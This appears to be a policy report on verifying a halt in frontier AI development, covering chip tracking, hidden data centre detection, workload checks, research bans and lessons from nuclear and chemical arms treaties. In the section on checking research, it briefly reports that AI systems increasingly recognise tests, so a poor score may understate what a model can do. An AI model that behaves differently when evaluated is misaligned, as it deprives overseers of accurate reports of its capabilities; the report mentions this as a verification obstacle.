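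A country that paused AI development would also have less time to wait for a rival than countries that paused nuclear testing had. Kennedy's pledge led to a treaty in eight weeks, but the United States took almost a year to follow the Soviet moratorium of 1991, and China took nearly four years more. In Gan's baseline example, a country that froze AI development alone would have about five months to reach a mutual halt and would lose its lead after twelve months. Of the nuclear examples, only Kennedy's would have been fast enough, and the Soviet government already wanted that treaty.

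Congress could make an AI freeze easier for China to follow by copying the better features of these nuclear testing moratoria. Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year, and the American law of 1992 began with a nine-month pause. An AI freeze could similarly last six months, admit Chinese inspectors from the first day, and continue only if China stopped too. This would limit what the United States lost if China refused. But American companies would then resume the same work after six months, so the freeze would do less for people who fear that those companies will build something uncontrollable.

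## Whether a halt in AI development can be verified

Foreign inspectors checking a halt would have to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model at the data centres they knew about, and that there were no data centres they did not know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their working paper, mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, draws on earlier studies and 18 interviews with experts. They conclude that states could eventually become confident that others were complying, but that engineers have yet to build many of the tools or test them against a determined cheat.

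Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the literature and consulted experts for *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimate that most methods need years of research and development. However, physical access can often replace the missing technology, so a government willing to let inspectors into its data centres would not have to wait. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

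The three studies broadly agree, but none tested verification in practice. The few practical tests that have been done mostly involved chips and buildings, which are easier to check than software or research.

### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so officials could follow each new chip from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system in which they would track it through fabrication, testing and packaging until it reached a monitored data centre. They would normally refuse to let chips leave the system, and would stop production at any factory they could not track. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether.

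Existing chips are harder to track because companies have already sold them all over the world. Under most proposals, owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they agreed to the visits.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in several countries would send it signals and time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was near that server. Each reply would carry a digital signature made with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method probably needs more secure chips than today's. Its advantage is confidentiality, since it might reveal only a chip's approximate location, whereas a visiting inspector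 sees the building, the hardware and its layout.

Using public information, Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, *How to Catch a GPU* reports. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to company records should do better, but a million chips is about ten times as many as Fithian thinks were used to train GPT-6 Astra.

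Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI has used indictments and press reports to estimate how much computing power smugglers have taken to China. In one case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion through an intermediary. Bloomberg's reporting also suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Both cases are allegations, but the second shows how inspectors could detect a shortfall by comparing import records with the number of chips on site, which a count alone would not reveal.

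### An invented example: 100,000 missing chips

Suppose, for illustration, that the members of an agreement declare 10 million chips and inspectors can count them to within 1%. Even with that accuracy, 100,000 chips could be missing. That is about as many as GPT-6 Astra probably needed, and about six times the 16,384 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

Repeating the count would not help much, because a second team visiting the same buildings would miss the same hidden chips. Factory records would be more useful. If they show that no more than 10.03 million working chips can exist, then at most 30,000 are missing from the count. A training run that takes four to six months on 100,000 chips would take 13 to 20 months on 30,000, giving inspectors much longer to find it.

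Other checks could reduce the remaining danger. If a search by intelligence agencies and a whistleblower programme each had an even chance of exposing a secret project, it would escape both only a quarter of the time. This assumes the two checks fail independently, but a government could defeat both at once by running a small, loyal team at a well-hidden site. Factory records add little if the government hiding the chips also controls the factory, so records from Taiwan would be better evidence about Chinese chips than records from China's own chipmakers.

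The same percentage error in the chip count also becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows. A 1% error in counting today's 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips. In the Plan A scenario, the covert project has only a quarter of 1% of the world's chips. If a halt let companies keep adding chips, the count would have to become more accurate over time.

### Finding hidden data centres

If chips are missing, the next step is to look for the buildings that house them. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100 chips. This was a single test with few small sites, so the true detection limit could be higher or lower, and intelligence agencies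 may have better methods.

Data centres are usually recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips might occupy only 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. With 100 chips, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

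Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres, unlike most offices and shops, use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many, but they would struggle to visit the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size needed to run about 100 H100 chips. They would also have to rule out ordinary buildings that use a similar amount of power.

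Epoch AI has also searched for real data centres, using satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The search concentrated on the largest sites and located about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide a lot of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it.

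Satellite images also help check what companies have declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a Khazna site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The images contradicted some of the companies' announcements, so inspectors should not rely on announcements and permits alone.

None of this evidence covers a government that is trying hard to hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that in that case nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that satellites would be most useful for detecting these unusual sites during construction and maintenance, not during operation.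 If that is also true of other types of site, governments should start watching before a halt begins.

A large training run is also hard to keep secret because it needs so much maintenance. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Keeping a hidden cluster working would take skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

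Scher and Thiergart propose looking for secret data centres but relying more on tracking chips, because the chip supply chain is narrow. New methods allow several modest data centres to train one model together, so finding only the largest buildings may not be enough. Satellites reveal little that an owner has hidden from overhead view. Searching a suspicious building could expose military or commercial secrets unrelated to AI, so governments would presumably resist such searches most.

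### Telling training from permitted use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. This is easy if the chips are switched off, because the operator can cut the power to a whole data centre at one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. But most designs for a halt would let people keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training.

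One method is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit:

1. The operator records what each group of chips did and for how long.
2. Inspectors check a sample of these records, for example by repeating parts of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trust.
3. They subtract the verified hours from the total the chips could have worked.
4. They check that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

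The last step requires great accuracy. Suppose inspectors account for 98% of a year's work by 100,000 chips. The other 2% is 17.5 million chip-hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. That is 25 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The second step also needs a data centre secure enough for both countries to trust with the code and data, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

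Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer customers by sending only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not need to see any code.

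*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives figures for limiting the connections between server racks. High-speed cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Replacing them with ordinary connections of 100 megabytes a second would cut the data rate by a factor of 4,000. A device on the cable could confirm an even lower limit of 100 kilobytes a second, which is still enough to send text.

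Each isolated group could still do some training. At the speed assumed above, 128 chips would take about 23 days to reach 10^23 operations, the MIRI draft's cap on further training of an existing model. Connection limits are therefore better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing a strict ceiling. Companies also keep publishing ways to train models over slower connections, as *The Closing Window* notes.

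The post also considers methods that are less ready. Inspectors could regularly erase the chips' memory so that nobody could save the progress of a secret training run. But they would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory in a server rack, which may be impossible if they do not know about all the hardware in it. Alternatively, the chips could generate proof that agreed work was using up their capacity. This is probably practical, according to the post, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

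Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods, which they call layers. They designed each layer to verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they do for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
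| Network taps | Devices that both countries have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals to check that the declared work adds up | Needs new sensors and trusted data centres for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
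| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but cheaters could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The device would sit beside an AI chip, compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing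 such devices as work to be done.

Each method also exposes different secrets. A device that measures only the amount of data leaving a group of chips reveals little about the model. Repeating a company's work requires its code and data, and possibly its customers' messages. Better encryption and secure hardware could let a machine check this material without showing it to the inspectors, but each country would first have to trust the machine.

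AI Frontiers describes a proposal for countries to place inspectors inside each other's frontier AI companies, which would avoid the need for most of the new technology. Inspectors could question staff and compare company records with the hardware, making a large unapproved training run at a known company very hard to conceal. However, they would learn a great deal about the company's methods, and they could not find a laboratory that a government had kept secret.

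Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to convince the world all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers, and inspectors could then ask to see the customers and their payments. The argument is good for very large training runs but weaker if a dangerous model needs far fewer chips. Inference-only chips would make many of these checks unnecessary once the old chips were gone.

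### Checking restrictions on research

A halt that stopped only large training runs would still let researchers discover how to do more with smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on such research, from search warrants to automatic reviews of code. A few, such as explaining the rules to researchers, encourage compliance without verifying it.

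Many algorithmic ideas take little hardware to develop. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and no known method could reliably find every such server in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful, and would then be easier to detect.

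Whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work are probably the best ways to find a covert project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer whistleblowers similar rewards, and asylum for them and their families. Governments could set this up quickly, but it would probably work less well in a country where people cannot safely leave or speak to foreigners.

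Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent mistreatment. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A suspicious result might justify further investigation but would not prove a violation.

Declared AI companies would be easier to monitor. Full-time auditors could work there, much as regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and software could search their code and experiment records and show inspectors only suspected violations. Companies already scan code automatically for bugs and security flaws, but it is much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software examined all the code and that nobody fooled it.

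Inspectors could also test a company's models for large improvements, which would suggest that it had continued training or research in violation of the halt. However, AI systems increasingly recognise tests, so a poor score may understate what a model can do. A covert project would not submit its model for testing.

Criminal penalties would deter many people. The paper informally estimates that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but describes this estimate as speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. Even a tenth of today's effort could produce important advances over a long halt.

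AI systems that do research would make detection harder. A project run by people needs scientists, who might reveal it, but a fully automated one would need only computing power and a capable model. But inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people, without raising the same legal and moral objections. Such monitoring works only on chips that the inspectors know about, so secret data centres are, according to the paper, the hardest problem for a ban on research.

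Checking research also exposes more confidential information than counting chips does. Auditors might see unpublished ideas, private messages and business plans, and monitoring software could record much of a researcher's working day.

### Why strict limits are harder to verify

The size of the forbidden training run largely determines how well inspectors can enforce a halt. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach each of three proposed ceilings in six months, again assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

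| Training ceiling (operations) | Who proposes it | Chips needed to reach it in six months | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Anthony Aguirre; Andrea Miotti and colleagues | About 160,000 | Probably, if nobody hides it |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues; the September bill | About 1,600 | Probably not |
| 10^24 | The MIRI draft | About 160 | Almost certainly not |

The proposals from Aguirre and Miotti's group would also require licences for training above 10^25 operations, so they would face some of the same difficulty at that lower level. Baker and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their confidence does not extend to enforcing the lowest ceiling against a small hidden site.

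A low ceiling would still have some use. Inspectors could enforce it in declared data centres, where most chips would be, and law-abiding developers would not train larger models anyway. But to stop a determined government from breaking it, inspectors would have to track nearly every chip, since they could not expect to find undeclared data centres.

Better algorithms make even a high ceiling harder to enforce. If the compute required kept falling threefold a year, a model that needs 160,000 chips now would need 10,000 in about two and a half years. Its developer could then train it at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. A ban on research could slow this decline, but it would be harder to enforce than the limit on training.

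Governments could lower the compute ceiling as training became more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a model achieves a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to look for smaller sites after each revision.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by having it work longer on a problem or produce many answers and select the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can reach frontier-level performance this way. Checks on training alone would miss this improvement, so a halt might eventually also need to limit how people use existing models.

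*The Closing Window* reports that the number of chips in smaller countries, outside the United States and China, is growing rapidly through both smuggling and legal sales. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a halt unenforceable, and governments may find out only after that many exist.

If both governments granted access, a halt on training far beyond today's frontier could probably be checked fairly well with existing methods, mainly human inspectors, chip counts and satellites. A lasting ban on much smaller training runs and the research behind them would need tools that do not yet work, and would still leave more opportunities to cheat.

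### What a country can check alone

A country with a national freeze can use almost any of these checks on its own companies but only some of them on a rival. It can photograph foreign data centres from space without permission, but it needs the rival's cooperation or a successful spy to find out what the chips inside are doing.

| What to check | What a country can do alone | What needs the other government's consent | How ready the checks are |
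|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Study sales and export records, and production records from friendly countries | Count chips on site and audit the other country's factories | Inspectors could begin counting now, but secure location reports need better chips |
| Data centres | Use satellites, public documents and spies | Fly over sites, obtain electricity records and search buildings | Researchers have tested satellite searches on a few large sites |
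| Workloads | Rely on spies and informants | Install taps and sensors, repeat declared work and read company logs | Human audits could begin soon, but most technical methods are only proposals |
| Research | Read publications, test released models and offer asylum to whistleblowers | Interview researchers, review code and station auditors in companies | Interviews and whistleblower programmes are ready, but reliable automatic reviews are not |

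A country that makes chips could build location reporting into those it exports, and buyers would have to accept it or go without the chips. But this would not cover chips that a rival country made itself or had already bought.

The checks a country can make alone may be good enough to guide policy during a national freeze. A government that has halted development unilaterally mainly needs to know how quickly its rival is catching up. It can roughly estimate this by watching new data centres and testing the models foreign companies release, though it may miss an important model that a company keeps private.

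A verified international halt requires stronger evidence, because each government has to know that its rival is not developing AI beyond the agreed limits. Both would have to admit inspectors to places they normally keep closed and accept that the inspectors might learn things unrelated to the halt.

Either country could begin preparing now without the other's consent. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which experts try to defeat the checks. The United States could run these in American data centres, and the results would help with domestic regulation even without a treaty. They would also show what monitoring costs, which in Gan's model largely determines how long a mutual halt can last.

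## What inspection did for earlier arms agreements

Governments have signed arms agreements with and without inspectors, and comparing them gives some evidence of what inspection adds. Members usually cheated less, or got caught sooner, when inspectors had wide access. But inspectors could not make governments act on the findings.

| Agreement | How members checked compliance | Serious violations that came to light | What became of it |
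|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | A very large Soviet programme | Still in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | Attacks by Syria, and probably by Russia | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Data exchange, satellites, and inspections until 2001 | A banned Russian missile | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Data exchange, satellites and inspections | None that exceeded the main limits | Expired in 2009 and 2026 |
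| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspections of declared sites, with wider access since 1997 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya, North Korea and elsewhere | Still in force, but North Korea left in 2003 |

### Biological and chemical weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and had American stocks destroyed, without asking any other country to do the same. He gave up little, because commanders thought germs too slow and unpredictable for battle and the United States kept its nuclear weapons. The renunciation made a treaty easier to negotiate, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

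The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and included a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

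Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. This is one man's recollection, and Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. But Chinese officials might similarly doubt that an American freeze on AI was real.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said inspectors would miss cheating because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. They also said inspections would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets.

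The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit ordinary chemical plants, many of them privately owned. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Both the United States and Russia missed their deadlines, by eleven and five years respectively, but inspectors could confirm that both had finished.

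Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but kept some of its programme secret. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and investigators concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of one investigation, and the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did little more than suspend Syria's voting rights. Inspectors gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

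Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. Within six months, according to the British government, Russian intelligence officers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Russia denies this. Inspectors had correctly verified that Russia destroyed what it had declared, but that could not prove that it had declared everything.

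Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) cites this as a model for the MIRI draft treaty. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria. A government that wrongly accuses a rival embarrasses itself and invites a search of its own sites, so the right to search anywhere may deter violations less than the treaty's text suggests.

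Inspection explains only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Countries signed the chemical convention after the Cold War, when rivals trusted each other more. Inspectors can also weigh tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a laboratory can regrow a microbe from a single vial. In this respect, AI chips are more like nerve agents and algorithms more like microbes, so the chemical convention is a better precedent for counting chips than for banning research.

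### How inspectors checked the missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits they could verify without inspectors. Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, each used satellites to count the other's missile silos. The Soviet government had rejected inspections for fear of spying, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, because many of these missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the compromise, in which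 American inspectors watched the gate of a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The INF Treaty, START I and New START all combined the same three checks:

1. Each country told the other how many missiles it had, of what types and where, and kept the list up to date.
2. Inspectors visited a limited number of listed sites each year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty, and mostly counted and measured.
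3. Satellites, and presumably spies, looked for missiles at sites that were not on the list.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Their right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because it discovered the missile. But the discovery did not stop Russia from deploying the missile.

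The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government often keeps observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped, because officials want to protect the process. Such a delay would be much more dangerous in an AI halt. In Gan's example, if a country takes two months to restart development, the halt can last eight months less, and five years of hesitation would be longer than the whole halt.

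New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. During an inspection, the host opened a missile's front end, and inspectors counted the warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. Austin Long, a former US defence official, says in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* that the inspections helped each side's intelligence agencies understand the other's forces. That knowledge is reassuring in peacetime, but it could also help a country plan an attack.

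Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits until it expired. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials wanted a new treaty that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limits long-range nuclear weapons.

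New START's last years suggest that a limit can hold for a while after inspections stop. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so each country could still rely partly on what inspectors had seen earlier. But in Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so an old chip count would soon be useless.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Those other members must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors usually check the material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could make a weapon from it. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, an amount the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched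 uranium. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detection.

The inspectors had little power to look for secret sites. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, doubted that most countries could build them, and considered wider searches politically unacceptable. Iraq exploited this weakness, partly by working in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. Other governments discovered the scale of its programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. By then Iraq may have been less than a year from a first nuclear test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review by the American think tank CSIS.

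The IAEA responded by using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and by drafting the Additional Protocol, which it approved in 1997. Countries that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the declared sites with 24 hours' notice and can request access to others. They still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

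More than 130 countries have accepted the protocol, but it has rarely been tested by a country seeking nuclear weapons. Baker knows of only one such case, Iran, which denies seeking them. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites. Checks under the protocol are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for secret activities in 60 of the 132 countries that applied it.

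Inspectors gave other governments early warning about North Korea, but those governments failed to stop it from building a nuclear weapon. In 1992 the inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. A decade of negotiations and temporary agreements followed, until North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Governments had about 14 years between the first warning and the test, but they might have only months to respond to a violation of an AI halt.

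### Why countries refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries arm at great expense, even when an agreement could leave them all better off, because the openness needed to prove compliance can also help an enemy. An inspector looking for banned weapons in a military base may learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a country could open its territory to prove that it was complying.

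Their model has one country that might arm and another that watches it. Each round, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success leaves the cheat better off by *G* than if its rival caught and punished it. Complying brings a reward worth up to *S*, which the cheat loses if its rival finds out. The rival finds out if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if monitoring detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if:

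[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With the invented values *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2, monitoring has to detect at least a third of failed attempts if arming has a 10% chance of success each round, and at least 87.5% if the chance is 20%. A country that can arm faster therefore has to be much more open.

The model also sets an upper limit on openness. If inspectors learn too much, the inspecting country may prefer to attack or build up its own forces, so the other country will not let them in. Suppose inspectors would detect 60% of attempts with the most access the other country can safely allow. An agreement is then possible in the slower case but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could have as much access as they needed.

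Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit aircraft or armies. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how weak its forces were. During the Cold War, the SALT I agreements became possible once satellites could check compliance, and the INF Treaty became possible once negotiators had made inspection safer.

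Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors because he feared what they might expose. The organisation that hid the weapons programmes also protected him personally, and the CIA had placed spies on earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the US invasion in 2003.

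Almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries took place in these three settings. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the theory explains. Governments also refuse inspections for domestic reasons, or because they intend to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's evidence is more persuasive where officials mention fear of exposure in private records, as British and Iraqi officials do.

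Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of running inspections as negligible. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, that cost largely determines how long a halt lasts, but the paper leaves out the danger of exposure. An AI halt would have to overcome both the cost and the danger.

### What inspectors would see in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer at sites that private companies run in open societies, with few military secrets nearby. American data centres are privately run in an open society, but companies increasingly use the same ones for military and intelligence work as for customer services. Chinese society is more closed, so China would presumably have more to fear from foreign inspectors.

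Technical secrets are also easier to steal from a data centre than from a nuclear site. A nuclear inspector who learned how a centrifuge worked would still need a factory to build one, whereas someone who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model on any suitable chips. The United States would have more to lose from such theft because its models are ahead, and stolen methods would help China catch up if the halt collapsed.

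Baker is cautiously optimistic about these problems. He reviews the objections governments would probably raise and argues that, with preparation, each could become no harder to overcome than one governments overcame in nuclear arms control. The table applies his comparison to a halt.

| Worry | What countries accepted in nuclear inspections | Possible equivalent for AI | What makes AI harder |
|---|---|---|---|
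| Revealing locations | The United States and the Soviet Union listed their nuclear missile bases | Each country lists its large data centres | The list grows and changes quickly |
| Exposing secrets | Inspectors counted warheads under soft covers | Inspectors count chips and check cables without reading code | A chip count does not show what the chips are doing |
| Commercial disadvantage | Nuclear powers volunteered their own civilian plants for inspection | The United States and China both open their companies' data centres | The leading companies have more secrets to lose |
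| Disrupting work | Treaties limited the number of visits and required notice | Short visits, with automatic checks between them | Code can be deleted in seconds, before inspectors arrive |

Revealing locations can be dangerous. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Both governments had their own intelligence on the sites, so inspection did not cause the attack, but Chinese or American officials could still cite the attack as a reason to keep a data centre secret.

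Hiding secrets from inspectors is harder with AI. A soft cover works for missiles because the treaty limits the number of warheads, which has little to do with their design. For AI, whether a computation is allowed depends on what it does, and that may be the company's most valuable secret. Engineers would need the equivalent of a soft cover for software, such as a chip that keeps a tamper-evident log and reveals only whether the rules were followed. Baker says such methods still need research, and his argument depends on them working.

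Inspections can protect secrets in other ways too. Hosts checked nuclear inspectors' equipment and escorted them everywhere, and video cameras did not transmit live pictures. A 1998 IAEA history that Baker cites reports no proven leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. The agency was judging its own record, but the claim covers nearly three decades and a great deal of commercially sensitive material.

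Baker also recommends beginning with a limited system and making it easy to expand. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors, then covered all declared nuclear facilities, and later began to look for secret ones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise inspected medium-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more to them. But these steps took decades, and the improvements that needed each country's ratification spread slowest. An AI agreement should therefore let its inspectorate adopt new tools without a new treaty.

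Baker wrote the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own. It covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He says algorithms are harder to track, so his optimism doesn't extend to the research bans that a long halt would need.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed

No country has built a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the NPT. Free Beacon cites four new nuclear powers as evidence that the treaty failed, but three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined, and historians generally think Israel had a bomb by 1967, before the treaty existed. The fourth, North Korea, joined but left before its first test.

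In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. This does not prove that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked, because Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

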